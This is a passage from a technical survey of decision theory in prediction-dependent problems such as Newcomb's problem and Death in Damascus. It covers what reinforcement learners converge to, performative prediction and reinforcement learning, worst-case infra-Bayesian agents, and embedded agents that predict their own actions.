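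GGT meets both conditions wherever it applies. For some problems with discontinuous responses, however, no theory that meets them makes the best policy compatible.

In their example, a demon predicted yesterday whether the agent would drink a bottle of wine with any positive probability, and poisoned the wine if so. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. If the agent drinks with probability p, V is −100p, so the best policy is never to drink.

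Suppose the agent believes that this is its policy. If it is the demon, its choice makes no difference, because the agent will leave the bottle alone anyway. If it is the agent, the wine is certainly good and drinking gains 1. Under a theory that is faithful and not fanciful, the agent has some credence that it is in this second position and none that it faces a poisoned bottle, so it wants to drink. The slope condition holds here because V slopes downwards from p = 0, but the condition no longer guarantees compatibility when F is not differentiable.

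The demon in this example can distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of one in a trillion. If it instead ran 100 simulations and poisoned the wine when any of them drank, the dependence function would be smooth. The best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 0.00005, and that policy would be compatible by the general result.

Giving up the two conditions does not help much. Cooper and colleagues consider dependants that follow the agent's policy in small steps, like a digital display that rounds down. Between two steps, a range of policies has the same V. Because a theory of belief must not depend on the utilities, they can vary the utilities to show that a theory that permits the best policy in all these problems must treat the agent's action as making no difference when the agent randomises. Such a theory therefore permits every mixed policy, even when the steps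 are so small that the dependants are almost exact copies.

### Draws that are not independent

The result also requires dependants to randomise independently of one another once their policies are fixed. In another version of the Adversarial Offer, the predictor simulates the buyer once and puts $3 in the box the simulated buyer does not take, or in a random box if the simulated buyer refuses the offer. If the buyer and the simulation randomise independently, the buyer's best policy is to choose a box by tossing a fair coin. This earns $0.50 on average and is the only CDT+GT policy.

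Suppose instead that the simulation uses the same random numbers as the buyer, so their actions always match. Any box he buys is then empty, and he should refuse. But if he expects to refuse, he thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so he expects to gain $0.50 by buying. The possibility that he is the simulation gives him no reason to refuse, because a real buyer who refuses gains nothing from a full box. So he buys if he has any credence in being real.

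Dropping ratifiability does not solve CDT's problem here. Cooper and colleagues show that whatever the buyer initially believes about his own actions, at least one box looks better to him than refusing, provided that he has some credence in being real and learns nothing new about what his copy does from the fact that he exists. The same difficulty arises with a seeded random number generator, and self-locating beliefs do not remove it.

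### What a causal decision theorist could accept

The theorem does more than restate the best policy, because a causal agent still compares single actions by their effects while holding its other choices fixed, and its beliefs still cannot depend on the utilities. The wine example also shows that the method can fail. A causalist who already thinks that prediction creates uncertainty about who is choosing can use GGT to extend that view from simulators to less direct predictors.

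It is much less clear whether an agent should have this uncertainty when it can tell itself apart from the dependants. If Dorothea wears red shoes and Theodora wears blue ones, Dorothea can tell which twin she is by looking at her feet. With ordinary self-locating beliefs, she then gives all her credence to being Dorothea, and CDT recommends defecting. Cooper and colleagues mention a case of this kind and take it as a reason not to restrict the agent's credence to states that match its observations. Without that restriction the theorem still holds, but Dorothea must give credence 5/6 to being at one of her sister's awakenings even while she can see her own red shoes.

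The weights create a related difficulty because the credences depend on them. In the medicated version, raising Theodora's weight from 2 to 3 would lower Dorothea's credence in being herself from about 17% to 12%, though nothing in the story would have changed. GT can rely on a count of the copies, but when nobody runs any copies, only the slope of F is fixed. The credences look more like a way of dividing up that slope than an answer to where the agent is.

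The slope itself is evidential. Suppose the predictor that reads the agent's DNA at birth is right 75% of the time. With a weight of 1, GGT gives the agent credence 1/2 in being the prediction. One-boxing then gains 1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500, so the agent takes one box. But the same reasoning applies to Nozick's baseball player. If he thinks the fatal gene is less likely given a policy of playing baseball, one could treat the gene as a dependant, and GGT would give him credence in occupying its place. He would then play baseball to avoid the disease, which is the reasoning Nozick thought absurd.

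A defender can reply that an agent could be a prediction of its choice but could not be a gene. Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that agents should identify with whatever behaves as they do might support this distinction. But the model accepts any dependence function, so someone has to decide which correlations to enter before the calculation starts, and CDT and EDT disagree about that decision. A causal theorist has a causal reason to count the response of a predictor that simulates the agent. When the predictor reads DNA instead, GGT reproduces the evidential verdict by assuming that the agent might be the prediction.

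The post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* discusses people who give up either EDT or a rule such as the self-indication assumption because combining them leads to Dutch books and double-counting. GGT instead keeps CDT and finds beliefs that work well with it. As with the Sleeping Beauty bets, however, good results do not show that the beliefs are correct.

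## What value-based learners converge to

An agent needs a model of its predictor to reason about where it is located or how many copies of it exist. Many learning programs have no such model. They try actions, record the rewards, and increasingly take whichever action has brought the best rewards. Bell and colleagues studied such learners in policy-dependent problems and found that if a learner settles on a policy at all, it is one that CDT can endorse, even though nobody gave the learner a decision theory.

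### What the learner's averages measure

A value-based learner keeps a number Q(a) for each action a. Suppose it faces the same one-shot problem many times. Whenever it takes a and receives a reward r, it updates the number by the rule

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r,

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1/n on the nth occasion, Q(a) is the plain average of all the rewards that have followed a. In problems with many states, the learner keeps a number for each action in each state. The popular rule called Q-learning then adds to r the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

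The learner also needs a way to turn these numbers into a policy. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest Q with probability 1 − ε and otherwise explores by trying another. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. It chooses almost evenly among the actions when β is high and concentrates on the action with the highest Q as β falls.

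In a policy-dependent problem, the environment responds to the learner's current policy π while the learner tries an action a, so the average reward for a is q(a;π), the quantity that CDT maximises. In Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, a learner that currently takes one box nine times in ten averages 9 from one-boxing and 14 from two-boxing, so it shifts towards two-boxing. By the time it takes one box only one time in ten, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6. Two-boxing averages 5 more throughout, and the learner never compares the 10 from always taking one box with the 5 from always taking both.

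Bell and colleagues compare two-boxing to careful driving by autonomous cars. A fleet that learned from its daily results would become steadily more careful. Careful days would still go better than aggressive days, even after the fleet had become worse off than when it started. Human drivers reportedly already bully timid autonomous cars.

### A learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner whose policy converges to some limit π. It assumes that the learner is

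- greedy in the limit, which means that the probability of taking an action whose Q is clearly below the highest shrinks to zero;
- accurate in the limit, which means that if the policy converges to π, each Q(a) converges to q(a;π).

Under these conditions π is ratifiable, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. To prove this, suppose action b is worse than the best action under π by some amount δ. Because the learner is accurate in the limit, Q(b) eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest Q. Because the learner is also greedy in the limit, its probability of taking b goes to zero, so π never takes b.

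Accuracy is the harder condition to meet. Bell and colleagues prove that it holds for learners that store their values in a table and update them by Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA. The proof requires the environment's response to be continuous and the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as they do when the nth rate is 1/n. The infinite sum lets the learner correct any early error, and the finite sum of squares lets random noise average out. The theorem also covers a learner that uses a neural network instead of a table, if the network's estimates converge to the correct values.

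A learner that meets both conditions can therefore converge only to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and only to choosing by a fair coin flip in Death in Damascus. In the coordination game, where always choosing a earns 2 and always choosing b earns 1, it can converge to either policy.

With limited exploration, the learner may stop trying an action and never correct its estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can only converge to a weakly ratifiable policy, under which all the actions it continues to take are equally good. Limited exploration can help the learner. In Newcomb's problem, a learner might never explore, average its rewards, and start with an optimistic guess of 20 for each action. If it takes both boxes first, it gets 5, because the predictor foresaw this. It then takes one box, gets 10, and never goes back. Its estimates now equal the values of the two deterministic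 policies, and it has chosen the better one. In Damascus, the same learner would die every time and record 0 for both cities.

### Learners that do not settle

A ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously, but a learner may be unable to reach it. The simplest case is an ε-greedy learner in Death in Damascus. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but the learner always chooses its current favourite with probability 1 − ε. As long as it keeps exploring, its policy cannot converge. If it mostly stays, Death is mostly in Damascus, so fleeing looks better and becomes the new favourite. Once it mostly flees, staying looks better and it switches back.

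Over the years such a man might spend half his days in each city, as he would if he tossed a coin each day. But he would survive much less than half the time, because Death responds to the policy he has that day. With ε = 0.01, V is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2, whereas tossing a coin gives 5.

A softmax learner can randomise more evenly, but it also fails in the Repellor Problem, a three-action problem constructed by Bell and colleagues. The actions form a cycle, and the reward for each is the probability of taking the next one. When all three probabilities are at least 1/4, each action also gets a bonus proportional to its own probability. Near an even mixture, the bonus is about 5 times that probability, which outweighs the cyclic reward. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, since all three actions are then equally good. But if one action becomes slightly more probable than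 the others, its reward rises, and the learner takes it still more often.

Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges in this problem. The proof applies to learners that explore forever, use the same learning rate for every action, and react ever more sharply to small differences in Q, as a softmax learner does when its temperature falls to zero. The rewards must also be random enough that no two averages are ever exactly equal.

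Similar failures occur in game theory under fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, but Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can cycle forever in other games.

In Bell and colleagues' model, the rule by which the environment responds to a policy never changes. Real drivers need time to learn how a new car behaves, and they may keep changing their behaviour after that. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when several agents learn at once, the values each one is estimating change as the others learn, so its estimates may not converge even with unlimited data. Stored experience also becomes misleading, because it was collected under a combination of policies that the agents no longer use.

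### How often the learner takes each action

A learner whose policy keeps changing may still take each action with a stable long-run frequency. Bell and colleagues derive conditions that these frequencies must satisfy in one-state problems where exploration goes to zero, so that the policy is almost deterministic at nearly every step.

1. All actions with a positive long-run frequency must earn the same when the learner takes them all the time. Nearly every reward for a comes from periods when the policy is close to "always a", so Q(a) approaches V(always a). An action with a lower value would drop out.
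2. If more than one action has a positive frequency, then each of them must have a rival that is at least as good while the learner is mostly taking that action. Otherwise the learner could stay with it forever.
3. Suppose the learner explores an action b infinitely often, almost always while it is mostly taking one of its frequent actions, yet the frequency of b goes to zero. Then either b looks no better than the frequent actions during at least some of those periods, or V(always b) is below the value of the frequent actions.

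In the version of Death in Damascus where the man has an even chance of escaping in Aleppo, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0. Under these conditions, he therefore cannot follow both policies with positive frequency. He also cannot stay almost all the time, because he earns 10 when he goes to Aleppo only to explore and 5 when he always goes there. If his frequencies converge, he therefore goes to Aleppo almost every time and earns about 5, compared with 6.67 for the best policy.

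In Newcomb's problem, a learner can meet the conditions while nearly always taking one box. Suppose an ε-greedy learner that averages its rewards is mostly one-boxing and earning about 10. Each time it explores two-boxing, it gets about 15, which raises its average for two-boxing. When that average passes 10, the learner switches to two-boxing, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the learner gets 5. One or two payoffs of 5 bring the average back below 10, and the learner returns to one-boxing. About one payoff of 5 offsets each exploratory 15, so these switches become rare as exploration becomes rare.

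The policy never converges because the learner's preferred action keeps switching, so this result does not contradict the theorem about ratifiable limits. A learner that starts out mostly two-boxing gets almost nothing whenever it explores one-boxing, so it keeps taking both boxes for a reward of 5. The good outcome therefore depends on early luck and on a predictor that reacts immediately to every switch.

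### Experiments with softmax and ε-greedy learners

In 2021, Bell and colleagues published experiments on small one-shot problems. They tested softmax learners on the version of Death in Damascus with a chance of escape in Aleppo. In this version, fleeing with probability 2/3 is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. In the symmetric version, the target would have been an even mixture, which any softmax learner also produces at high temperatures.

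The temperature on round n was n^−α, where α is now the cooling speed rather than the learning rate. A run counted as converged if, after 5,000 rounds, the learner valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more. Going to Aleppo is worth 6.67 under the ratifiable policy but only 5 under a policy of always going there. There were 20,000 runs for each α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

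Learners that cooled slowly enough converged reliably. The curve of success against α consistently had a kink at 0.5, which Bell and colleagues do not think is an artefact. The kink probably arises because the random error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^−0.5. To flee with probability 2/3, a softmax learner must value Aleppo above Damascus by 0.69 times the temperature. If the temperature falls faster than the random error, chance differences between the averages can become much larger than this gap and push the policy to one extreme.

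Bell and colleagues also tested learners on loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. The opponent draws its move from the learner's own policy, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. They ran five softmax learners with a temperature of 1/log t on round t, and five ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.01. The ε-greedy learners kept switching between moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge to a policy in this game, and that ε-greedy learners do not even settle into stable move frequencies.

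The payoffs suggest why the learner tends to move away from the only ratifiable policy, which is to play each move a third of the time. If the learner raises the probability of rock by a small amount x above a third, taken equally from paper and scissors, the value of rock rises by 4.5x, the value of paper rises by 6x, and the value of scissors falls by 10.5x. Rock is now better than the average move, so the learner tends to move further from the even mixture.

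Failing to converge does not hurt the learner in this game. The even mixture earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the lowest value of any policy, because wins and losses are equally common and the mixture makes both as frequent as possible. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 plays its highest-valued move 99% of the time. Its opponent plays the same move equally often, so they usually draw, and the learner averages about −0.09.

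### Assigning values to whole policies

Bell and colleagues contrast their learners with those that Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018) studied. The latter assign values to policies, or more generally to whatever the agent chooses. Such a learner comes to choose the option with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considers. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it might consider eleven policies, with p at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and try each many times. The average payoff of each policy would approach 5 + 5p, so the learner would end up always taking one box. In Damascus it would choose the fair coin.

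The number of policies grows quickly, reaching about 26 billion with ten states, two actions in each state, and eleven possible probabilities in each state. One way around this is to train a neural network to predict expected utility from a description of the policy, as Harb and colleagues proposed in 2020 for ordinary problems. Bell and colleagues think this would in principle avoid the failures they found, but that it remains to be seen whether it is practical.

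The method also requires the predictor to respond to the policy being tried. Suppose the learner draws a policy at random each morning, and the predictor knows only the average probability of one-boxing across all mornings, m. A policy that one-boxes with probability p then earns 10m + 5(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0. The learner still learns to take both boxes, even though it records values for whole policies, because changing which policy is drawn on a given morning leaves m unchanged.

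### The term that an ordinary policy gradient misses

Another large family of learning methods adjusts the policy directly. A policy-gradient method gives the policy a parameter θ, estimates how the expected reward changes with θ, and moves θ in the direction that increases the reward. The true rate of change of V has two parts, one from the change in how often the learner takes each action and one from the environment's response to the new policy.

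The standard estimate multiplies each reward by the rate of change of log π(a), where a is the action the learner has just taken. On average this gives

Σ π(a) q(a;π) (d log π(a)/dθ) = Σ (dπ(a)/dθ) q(a;π),

because π(a) times the rate of change of its logarithm is the rate of change of π(a) itself. The estimate therefore contains only the first part. It omits the environment's response, Σ π(a) (dq(a;π)/dθ).

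In an ordinary problem, the rules of the environment do not contain θ, so they drop out of the calculation and the learner can improve its policy without knowing them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the great convenience of the method. In a policy-dependent problem, the rules do contain θ, so leaving them out omits part of the calculation.

In Newcomb's problem, the part of the slope that the estimate omits is larger than the part it includes and has the opposite sign, so the learner moves steadily towards two-boxing. In Death in Damascus, the two parts are equal, which makes the estimate half the true slope. Its sign is right, so a learner that takes small enough steps still finds the fair coin. Bell and colleagues left the analysis of policy-gradient methods for later work.

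A learner can recover the missing term by changing its policy slightly, waiting for the environment to respond, and comparing the average rewards. In Newcomb's problem, a learner earns 7.5 at p = 0.5 and 8 at p = 0.6, which gives the correct slope of 5. This method requires no model of the predictor, but it takes many more trials than estimating from single actions.

### Stable and optimal predictions

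Machine-learning researchers found the same gap between two standards while studying predictions that influence what they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. In their framework, a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). They describe D(θ) as the result of an intervention that sets θ, so it reflects all responses to the model.

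A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that this model produces. The test for stability holds the data fixed and varies the model, just as the test for compatibility holds the predictor's response fixed and varies the action. Companies often retrain a model on recent data, deploy it, and repeat. If this process settles, it settles at a stable model.

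Their example is a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. For fixed data, the model with the lowest squared error sets θ equal to μ + εθ′, where θ′ is the parameter of the model that produced the data. A stable model has θ = θ′, so θ = μ/(1 − ε). The expected squared error of a model on its own data is

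1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = ε = 0.2, with retraining that starts from θ = 0.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | True chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, but they make the outcomes more extreme and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. One might well prefer the stable model here because its probabilities are correct. That preference would be harder to defend in Newcomb's problem, where V measures what the agent wants instead of its forecasting error.

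Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too sharply to the model. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data change too sharply. These results do not cover Newcomb's problem, because expected utility for a fixed prediction is a straight line in p and so lacks the required curvature. The stable and optimal policies are at opposite ends of that line.

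Stable models can also be far from optimal in prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where methods that look for stable models converge to the model with the highest loss on its own data, much as the even mixture is the worst policy in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. A later review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), describes several refinements of retraining, including one that slows the process to prevent large jumps between successive models. Such a refinement makes a stable model easier to reach but does not make it optimal.

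### From predictions to policies

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) extended the framework to agents whose policy changes both the rewards and the transitions between states. Their learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it, lets the environment respond, and repeats. They prove that this process converges to a stable policy under reasonable assumptions if the learner's objective includes a regulariser, a term that penalises extreme policies.

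Without a regulariser, retraining in Death in Damascus would switch forever between always fleeing and always staying. If the objective adds λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it mixes, the best response is a softmax policy with temperature λ. Near the fair coin, d = 1/2, each round of retraining then multiplies the man's deviation from it by −5/λ, so he converges to it if λ is above 5.

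Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, observe that all earlier work in this area aimed at stable policies, although Mandal and colleagues had shown that a stable policy can remain a fixed distance from the optimum. Their algorithm estimates the full slope of V, including the environment's response, by evaluating pairs of nearby policies. They prove that it reaches an approximately optimal policy in polynomially many steps. The proof requires the environment to respond smoothly, every state to come up often enough, and the regulariser to be strong relative to the environment's response.

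The optimum in the theorem includes the entropy bonus. In Newcomb's problem with λ = 5, retraining leads to one-boxing with probability 0.27 and an expected prize of about 6.3, while following the full slope leads to a probability of 0.73 and a prize of about 8.7. Both learners have the same entropy bonus, so the difference comes entirely from whether they account for the predictor's response. Neither reaches the 10 that a committed one-boxer gets, because the bonus rewards randomising.

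### Agents that score policies by their worst case

Another approach is for the agent to evaluate policies using a model of the environment instead of action values. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. When such an agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to several possibilities, it keeps all of them and evaluates each policy by the possibility that is worst for that policy. The agent in the paper lists candidate policies, calculates this worst-case value for each, and draws its action from the policy with the highest value.

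Aryal and colleagues tested the method on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1. If the program takes one box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy x predicts one-boxing with probability p(2x − 1) + (1 − x). Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds 10(2x − 1) to the expected winnings from the opaque box and gives up the 1 in the transparent box. The gain equals the loss at x = 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box when accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the optimal policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

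The program had the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that a program which maximises V(π) will one-box if it is given information about how predictions depend on its policy, but not how a learner could discover that dependence. The worst-case rule also has little effect here, since the program has no uncertainty about the environment.

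The agents do learn in a different experiment, in which the environment does not respond to the policy. They choose between two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that usually gives the higher reward occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct assumption did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

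### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that learn about themselves and their surroundings together. An ordinary Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it observes. The paper's "embedded" agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which specifies how both the agent and everything else behave. It also updates on its own actions, so an action can be evidence about other agents.

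This agent plans by conditioning on an action instead of intervening on it. Meulemans and colleagues chose this evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions.

Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs. The agent gives probability 1/2 to a universe in which both copies cooperate and 1/2 to one in which both defect. It expects 2 if it conditions on cooperating and 1 if it conditions on defecting. If it instead held the other copy's behaviour fixed at even odds, it would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting.

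The difference depends on beliefs that link the agent's policy to its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial beliefs treat the two as independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They argue that linked beliefs are reasonable because similar agents are common, for instance when several AI systems come from the same base model. A universe with similar agents also has a shorter description than one where every agent is different, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses initially considers it more likely.

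An agent's knowledge of its own policy can remove the evidential link between its action and the prediction. In a version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing, the other box always contains 5, and the predictor makes an independent draw from the agent's policy. If the agent is unsure whether it always takes one box or always takes both, taking one box is evidence that the opaque box is full, so one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 5. If the agent is instead certain that its policy is to take one box half the time, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever action it takes. One-boxing is then worth 5 and two-boxing is worth 10, as in the causal calculation. An evidential agent that learns its own mixed policy precisely will therefore want to depart from it whenever a causal agent would.

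Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent assigns positive probability to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs. In repeated games, such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately optimal given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Under additional conditions, they approach an equilibrium that is also optimal given the true similarities between the agents.

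Without those conditions, an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may remain wrong. Its policy can then persist for the same reason that one-boxing persists in a value-based learner that has stopped exploring. An embedded agent that always takes one box may keep believing that it would find a box empty if it took both, and no observation will correct that belief unless it tries taking both.
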